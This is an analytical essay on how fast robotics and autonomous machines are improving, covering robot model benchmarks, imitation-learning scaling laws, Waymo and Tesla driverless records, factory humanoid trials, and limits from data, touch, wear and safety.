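New tasks are harder. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Its staff searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material from a public dataset. Given only the instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then used those spoken instructions to train the part of the system that plans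 the steps, after which the robot could attempt the task without a coach. The robot did apply old skills to a new task, but a person had to supply the plan first.

The same model also folded laundry on a robot body for which the company had no laundry data. This body had two heavy industrial arms and had to move quite differently from the smaller robot in the folding recordings. The model succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Skilled operators, who had steered robots for 375 hours on average, did about equally well when they first tried to fold laundry with the heavy arms. In the air fryer test, by contrast, the task was new but the body was familiar.

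Google DeepMind has focused on controlling many bodies with one model. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) describes a model that can operate a humanoid's five-fingered hand, which has 22 separately moving joints. Google DeepMind (2026) tested a smaller version that runs on the robot itself, measuring separately how it handled new scenes, new instructions and new actions, which is more informative than a single score. But only selected testers can get that version, so most outsiders cannot repeat the measurements.

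Practice may also make robots more general. Reinforcement learning usually makes a robot better at the task it practises, but *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that practising many tasks at once can also make it better at tasks it did not practise. This happened only with a suitable mix of tasks and a method that estimates how promising each situation is. If this approach also works on a large scale, developers would not need demonstrations of every job.

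### How failures fall as training environments multiply

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured how much variety in the training data helps, using more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Let Y be the gap between a robot's score and a perfect score, and X the number of environments in its training data. The results roughly followed a power law:

Y = β · X^α

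The constant α is negative, so the gap shrinks as X grows. The same pattern held for the number of training objects. When the researchers added only demonstrations, keeping the environments and objects the same, they found no clear power law. Developers therefore seem to gain more from recording in a new kitchen than from recording more in one they have already used.

Suppose that the gap is the failure rate and that α is −1/2. Failures then fall with the square root of the number of environments, so halving them takes four times as many environments, and cutting them from 20% to 2% takes 100 times as many. A developer with recordings from 100 homes would need recordings from 10,000. Getting there would take two years if the number of homes grew tenfold each year, and more than six and a half years if it only doubled each year.

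This pattern has diminishing returns, since each additional home removes fewer failures than the last, but it has no ceiling. The prediction error of language models falls with compute in a similar way, though much more slowly.

A ceiling could still exist without showing up in the data. The researchers had only six data points per curve, too few to justify adding a constant for failures that more data can't remove. The table compares two made-up curves that both have a 20% failure rate at 100 environments. One follows the pure power law, and the other levels off at a 5% failure rate.

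| Training environments | Failures, pure power law | Failures, with a 5% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | 35% |
| 100 | 20% | 20% |
| 400 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 1,600 | 5% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 6.5% |

With 25 trials per measurement, the typical measurement error near the top of the table is about ten percentage points, which is too large to tell the curves apart there. Even at 400 environments, distinguishing a 10% failure rate from 12.5% with reasonable confidence would take more than 600 trials. On the curve with a floor, the robot never reaches a 2% failure rate, however many homes the developer adds.

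In November 2025, the start-up Generalist reported a power law on a much larger scale, for a model trained on about 270,000 hours of physical manipulation. Generalist measured how accurately the model predicted recorded movements. Lower prediction error should help robots complete tasks, but the result does not give a failure rate, because a robot can predict nearly every movement well and still drop a cup.

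Neither study shows how robots' ability to do new tasks grows. The 2024 law covers new objects and environments for a task the robot has already learned. Progress on new tasks could be faster or slower, or follow no such law.

### Blind tests on real robots

Companies choose the tasks, rooms and number of attempts in their own demonstrations. RoboArena, a network of seven universities and other academic institutions, removed most of that choice. Its evaluators pick a task and run two models one after the other in the same scene, without knowing which is which (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). The project had collected 10,783 attempts by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026).

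RoboArena's ranking shows which models are better, but not how good they are. If every model improved equally, the ranking would stay the same, so it can't show whether progress is rapid or has levelled off. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered to evaluate models but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena now marks models with few results.

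A newer project, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), pays full-time staff to run the trials and also records success rates. It reports 5,699 paired comparisons made between 17 September and 28 October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The evaluators tested five VLAs and three general language models. None had been trained on the specific tasks, which the evaluators made up from whatever was at hand.

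No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which ranged from picking things up to using tools. Evaluators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. Together, the systems completed 30.7% of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4, but only 0.4% at tasks rated 9 or 10. The exact percentages depend on how ambitious the evaluators were, but a general household robot would face these conditions.

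The general language models did surprisingly well. In 901 direct comparisons with a VLA, the language model got further with the task 394 times, the VLA got further 265 times, and they tied 242 times. Claude Opus 5.5 led on two types of robot and GPT-6 Astra on a third.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave each VLA 100 demonstrations of every task in a fixed set and tested it 25 times per task. The table shows the best average for each robot.

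| Robot | Best model | Success on five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | GR00T N1.7 | 82% |
| Franka, a research arm | π0.5 | 84% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | π0.5 | 94% |
| Unitree G1, a walking humanoid | none | 0% |

The staff had recorded the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot in the same surroundings, so the high scores show that present models learn a specific job quickly. A company could advertise "94% success" on this basis for a robot with almost no generality. Skill also did not transfer reliably between robot bodies. GR00T N1.7, which came first on the cheap arm, succeeded only 42% of the time on the Franka. On the humanoid, the best model met less than a quarter of the conditions for success on average.

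### The BEHAVIOR household challenge

Simulated tests are easier to repeat, so they measure the rate of progress better. The largest household test is Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge*, in which a simulated two-armed robot on wheels attempts 100 complete chores in seven virtual homes. Entrants get 200 demonstrations of each chore, and the organisers test the leading systems on hidden arrangements of the objects.

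The 2025 winner completed 12.4% of the hidden trials and the 2026 winner 48.2%, according to the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The odds of success grew more than sixfold in about a year. The 2026 test had twice as many chores and a 25% shorter time limit. On the 50 chores from 2025 alone, the second-placed system of 2026 completed 38.1% of the public trials, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, so easier new chores do not explain the rise.

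Much of this progress came from specialisation. The second-placed team started with a single world action model for all the chores, which completed 21.3% of the public trials. Adding small sets of extra weights for groups of similar chores raised this to 26.9%. More sets for skills such as picking up and opening, along with adjustments for particular chores, raised it to 40.9%. Nearly half of the final success rate therefore depended on knowing in advance which chores the robot would face. A household robot given a new request would not have that advantage.

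The 2025 winners, Larchenko and colleagues, entered again with a single improved vision-language-action model (VLA) for all 100 chores. On the original 50, their average score, which includes credit for partly finished chores, rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Training an existing method for longer still improved results, but teams that adopted other methods gained more.

Larchenko and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra practise some of the chores on which their VLA did worst, and used it for 14 of them. It scored 0.639 on those, against 0.108 for the VLA. The team had mostly picked chores on which GPT-6 Astra did better in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage. GPT-6 Astra also ran about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per attempt. The simulation pauses while the model computes its next action, but food on a real stove would keep cooking.

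Even official scores can differ from a team's own. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that A2-MEAS succeeded on 45.4% of the public trials, but an entry of the same name scored 32.0% on the hidden ones. The second-placed team scored 41% on both, so the hidden trials were not harder for everyone. One likely reason for the gap is that the system was tuned to the public trials, though the two versions may also have differed.

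### Scores on other simulated tests

Success rates rose even faster on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. On 4 August 2026 the best system succeeded in 14.9% of trials and π0.5 in 6.9%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). The next month, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) added GPT-6 Astra to a ranking of 40 public robot models, where it placed first. By November several teams had combined language models with better tools. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that beat an entry with a 56.4% success rate.

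Most of that jump came from a new way of controlling robots, much as reasoning raised scores for language models. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the VLAs on the August leaderboard would not have predicted it. The jump does not show that the new approach will keep improving at this pace, because the language models had already improved generally for years before teams first used them to control robots.

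Success in simulation can also look far more general than it is. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten tasks from RoboLab, a simulated test from NVIDIA, while π0.5 succeeded in 18. But when evaluators made up their own tasks for real robots, GPT-6 Astra was one of the models that stayed at or below 13% in every category. The RoboLab tasks were short, such as stacking blocks or turning a mug upright, and the trials did not include the worn grippers, odd camera angles and slippery objects of a real home.

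Simulation is still useful for ranking models. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks models in nearly the same order as RoboArena, which tests them on real robots. But even when the ranking is correct, a 98% success rate in simulation does not reliably predict the success rate in a real kitchen.

### Where robotics stands on the curve

Robot control was not levelling off in 2026. Scores on BEHAVIOR and RoboDojo rose several-fold, and part of the BEHAVIOR gain came from training an older type of model for longer. Success rates on unfamiliar real-world tasks were still low, which leaves much room for improvement.

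These facts suggest that general robots are at an early stage, but don't prove it. A robot that succeeds 13% of the time may be at the start of a long rise, or its method may stall at 20%. To tell which, researchers need a growth rate for the same kinds of task on real robots, but Nguyen and colleagues have published only one round of results so far. Companies have tested successive models in different homes on different chores, so their figures don't form a consistent series. Robotics has no equivalent of METR's time horizon, which places models from 2019 and 2026 on one scale.

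Some parts of robotics may also be closer to a ceiling than others. Robots learning a known task on a pair of fixed arms already succeed more than 90% of the time, which is close to the maximum score on the tests. They succeed far less often at unfamiliar tasks, and on the humanoid even 100 demonstrations of a task did not produce a single success. Across its many test runs, the second-placed BEHAVIOR team recorded at least one success on 79.5% of the public trials, about twice its average success rate. The robot often had the skills those chores required but could not use them consistently, so better reliability could raise scores considerably before the team needed to teach it anything new.

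## How long machines work unaided in the physical world

A robot that can do every step of a job may still fail to finish it, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and any failed step ends the job, it completes n steps with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step job about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Average number of steps per failure |
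|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 10,000 |

When a robot's success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%, it gains less than one percentage point but works ten times as long between failures. The time or distance between human interventions is therefore a better measure of autonomy than the success rate. It also shows how much labour the robot saves. If each intervention takes five minutes, one person can look after two robots that each need help every ten minutes, or 120 robots that each need it every ten hours.

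The formula underestimates how often robots that correct their own mistakes will finish a task. A robot that fails at 1% of steps but recovers from nine in ten of those failures completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. The time between human interventions also depends on where the machine works and how cautious its supervisors are, so a company can lengthen it by choosing easier conditions.

### Self-driving cars

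Cars have the longest record of this kind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) includes a series for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that drives the car while a person watches. METR used a website that collects owners' data on disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over. It converted miles into minutes by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If the risk of disengagement is constant, a car that needs help every 100 city miles on average, or every 200 minutes, has a 50% time horizon of 200 · ln 2, or about 139 minutes.

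The time horizon of Tesla's FSD doubled about every 20 months, while software horizons were doubling about every four. Over five years, those rates would multiply the driving horizon by eight and the software horizon by about 33,000. METR found no clear levelling off in driving, however. One weakness of the FSD data is that owners may switch the system on mainly where they expect it to work. METR also thought Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo did not publish the data METR needed.

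Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Kothari writes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million.

Waymo's driverless mileage then grew quickly. The Verge Today gives a total of 22 million miles by June 2024, EVMagz gives 96 million a year later, and Waymo gives 271 million by June 2026. The company therefore drove about 74 million miles in the first of those years and 175 million in the second.

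Growth in Waymo's weekly rides has recently slowed. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that they rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months, and that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000. It passed 500,000 later in the year, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, so the latest doubling took at least ten months.

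That slowdown is poor evidence of a limit on what the cars can do, because the number of rides also depends on permits, demand and the size of the fleet. Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their Californian miles in the third quarter of 2026 without a passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). One possible reason is that the company added cars faster than customers. Waymo is still expanding its territory, which now covers 15 markets. In one week of October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

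### Remote help and crashes

In the third quarter, remote staff assisted stopped Waymo cars in California 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. That is roughly seven hours of driving at the city speed METR assumes. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter, so by this measure the cars' ability to drive unaided did not improve over the summer. But a single quarter is too short to establish a plateau, and the cars were returning to freeways during that time.

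Waymo's remote staff normally advise the cars rather than steer them. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 were on duty in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Even with a stop every 206 miles, the company has removed most of the labour of driving.

Crashes are far rarer than requests for help. Driverless cars can be safe long before they can operate without people, because they can stop and request advice in unclear situations. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million driverless miles, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with 3.77 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo chose the method for that comparison, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favors the driverless cars. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police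 than for human drivers. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's human benchmark covers surface streets only, and freeways have proved harder. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned the company's cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026, after three cars drove into a construction zone and, the next day, another moved to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents occurred in May, and Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. The problem recurred little more than three months after freeway rides resumed. Waymo has now suspended them in all its markets.

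Tesla's driverless service is much younger. In July, Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By 18 October the service had driven 3.1 million miles in six cities in Texas and Florida, with two thirds of those miles in Austin, according to *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (Tesla Mag, 2026). In December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that this total may include supervised driving.

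Tesla reports no injuries over the 3.1 million miles, but it counts only collisions in which its own car made the first contact. Even with no injuries over that distance, the true rate could be as high as about one per million miles, which is higher than Waymo's. Tesla's cars have also driven in easier conditions. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* describes 43 federal crash reports for the service. The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway.

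Nobody outside Tesla can calculate how far its cars drive between interventions. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, records that seven companies, including Tesla and Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. California's data give a partial answer for Waymo, but Tesla has no driverless service there. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five cases in federal crash data in which Tesla's remote staff intervened.

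### A long lag, then rapid spread

Driverless taxis spread quickly after a long lag. Steady improvement can produce this pattern if a service must reach a minimum level of reliability before it can start. Suppose a car makes a serious error every 10 miles, that distance doubles every 20 months, and the company can remove the driver only when it reaches 10,000 miles. That takes about ten doublings, or almost 17 years. Until then there are no driverless rides, although the technology is improving exponentially. After that, rides can multiply as fast as the company can build cars and get permits.

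The number of driverless rides measures adoption, not the cars' ability. Someone who looked only at rides might have concluded in about 2018 that self-driving had hit a ceiling, or from the 2023 to 2025 figures that the cars' ability was doubling every five months. There is much less public data on ability. Tesla's series fits slow exponential growth, while Waymo's collision rate in California fell by about 40% between the second and third quarters of 2026 even though its need for remote help stayed the same.

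### Robots in factories, warehouses and homes

Figure's humanoid robots made the longest recent robot run with a published count. They had to find the barcode on each package, pick the package up and place it barcode down on a conveyor. Figure first showed this for an hour and then, on 13 May 2026, for eight hours, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026). Noqta (2026) reports that the livestream then continued past 200 hours and about 249,560 packages, with three robots taking turns and recharging themselves.

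This works out at one package every 2.9 seconds, close to the three seconds Figure gives for people. In a separate ten-hour contest, an intern beat a robot by a few hundred packages, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Says F.03 Humanoids Completed 200‑Hour Sorting Run*. At those speeds, the margin was a few per cent.

Figure ran the test itself, under much simpler conditions than those in a working warehouse. In Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, an investor explains that the conveyor was a loop and the same packages kept coming round. The 200-hour run also used a team of robots, so a fault in one need not have stopped it. The run is good evidence of endurance on a single repetitive task, but the package count does not show how many packages the robots placed wrongly.

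In April 2026 the Shanghai company AgiBot tested four of its robots on a production line in a Nanchang tablet factory, where they checked finished products for an eight-hour shift. 24 Chasa's *Хуманоидни роботи вече работят в китайски завод за електроника* reports 310 units an hour, a success rate above 99.9% and a speed comparable to people's. A later test at the same manufacturer lasted just over 64 hours across six days. TRT Haber's *İnsansı robotlardan tarihi sınav* reports more than 60,000 tasks and a success rate of 99.99%, which implies about six failures, or roughly one every ten hours for the whole group. The company supplied the figures, and the robots only had to handle parts up to a centimetre out of place.

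Other factory robots fail much more often. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the success rate of the robots, which sorted parts, rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. At 98%, a robot doing one task a minute would fail about ten times in a shift. But the average number of tasks per failure rose from about 10 to 50 in four months, which is more than two doublings. This is far faster than the self-driving trend, although early gains on one job in one factory are probably the easiest to make.

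Working unaided is much harder in homes than in factories because the jobs and surroundings vary. Figure's 56% success rate in unfamiliar homes is for single trials. At that rate, a robot would complete ten such chores in a row without a failure about 0.3% of the time. Long unaided shifts in factories therefore don't show how soon a household robot could work through a day alone.

Teleoperation can make a robot look more independent than it is. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied that anyone was steering the robots in the livestream, but viewers had no way to check. The start-up 1X openly planned for human operators to guide its home robot, Neo, through chores it had not learned. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried Neo in 2025, a person steered it through every task she saw. Robot makers do not routinely publish what share of a robot's working time is under human control,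 so success rates from different companies are hard to compare.

### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots will improve more slowly than chatbots because they have far less data to learn from. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. An hour of teleoperation produces only an hour of robot data. Xiaomi trained its model on 100,000 hours of recordings, or about 11 years. Generalist has 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, and Goldberg's estimate for text is about 3,200 times that.

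The comparison is rough, because an hour of camera images and movements contains different information from an hour of reading, and nobody knows how many hours of data a capable robot needs. If 100,000 years of data is the right target, robots could eventually reach it by recording as they work. AgiBot says it has built more than 15,000 humanoids. If all of them recorded eight hours a day, they would collect that much in 20 years, and a fleet ten times as large would take two years. Goldberg wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell, then let the robots collect data as they work, as Waymo's cars do.

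However, a fleet that repeats the same task all day adds little of the variety that robots seem to learn most from. Videos of people offer much more variety, but they don't record how hard a hand presses. Recordings of human behaviour still helped a great deal in Figure's home tests.

Simulation can provide practice without real robots. It has worked best for walking and balance, where engineers can calculate the forces fairly accurately. Cloth, friction and soft objects are harder to simulate, and skills learned in simulation have often failed to carry over to real rooms. The data gap is therefore a strong reason to expect slower progress in handling objects, but developers have several ways to narrow it.

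### Touch and dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot and former head of MIT's AI laboratory, doubts that more video would be enough. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that human skill depends on touch, which most robot training leaves out. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure. Brooks cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. Engineers had recorded sound and images for decades before neural networks learned from those recordings, but they have no comparable experience in recording touch.

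If Brooks is right, present methods could level off well below human dexterity, however many videos developers collect. But this limit would apply to training without touch, and engineers can add touch sensors. They are also making progress with some of the materials that should be hardest to handle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot separating two pieces of fabric will distort them if it grips too hard and lose them if it grips too lightly. Robots from the Chinese company Aitu now do such work in garment factories. This one job is far from general dexterity, but it shows that robots can handle some soft materials.

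### Wear and the cost of mistakes

Unlike software, motors, joints and batteries wear out. Figure tested the endurance of one of its humanoids by running it on a treadmill for nine days. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that the robot covered 348 miles in 1.2 million steps while attached to a power cable. Adcock said the aim was to find failures that short demonstrations miss. A flat treadmill is gentler than a factory floor, and nine days is very short for industrial equipment. But wear mainly raises costs. A company can replace parts or keep spare robots, as Figure did when its robots took turns, so wear doesn't limit what the robots can learn.

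Safety is a more serious obstacle. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot, because it may fall on them. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy. Wheels and lighter bodies reduce this danger but limit where a robot can go or what it can lift.

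Proving that a machine is safe also takes time. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. In June 2026, 17 years after the project began, Waymo's total was slightly below that. Any death would raise the requirement, and in principle a major software change restarts the count. Developers can learn faster from more common events, such as injuries. At the human injury rate where Waymo operates, a fleet with no injury crashes would need less than a million miles to show that it was doing better than human drivers.

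AI can shorten the engineering that comes before these tests. In NVIDIA's 2023 Eureka project, GPT-4 wrote the scoring rules that simulated robots used to learn by trial and error, and its rules beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. Stronger models can now also write control programs and build simulations. But they can't speed up a real test drive, so testing will take up a growing share of development time as the engineering gets faster.

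### Slow physical progress and a ceiling on AI in general

Doubling every 20 months is slow compared with software, but it is still exponential growth. The main obstacles in robotics also do not apply to all of AI. Proving theorems, for example, requires no sense of touch, and a failed proof carries no risk of physical injury. In autumn 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics while robots still failed at most unfamiliar tasks, so a plateau in robotics would not imply one in mathematics or programming.

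Slow progress in robotics could still hold back the rest of AI. People build the data centres, power stations and chip factories that AI needs for compute, and they carry out many of the experiments that produce its scientific data. If robots can't take over much of this work, the supply of labour and the pace of construction will continue to limit how fast compute and data grow.

The history of self-driving also matters for digital jobs in which a mistake can do serious harm, such as moving money or changing a hospital's records. An AI agent may do such a job well in a demonstration years before anyone can safely let it work unsupervised, and its use may barely grow in those years even if its reliability keeps doubling at the expected rate.
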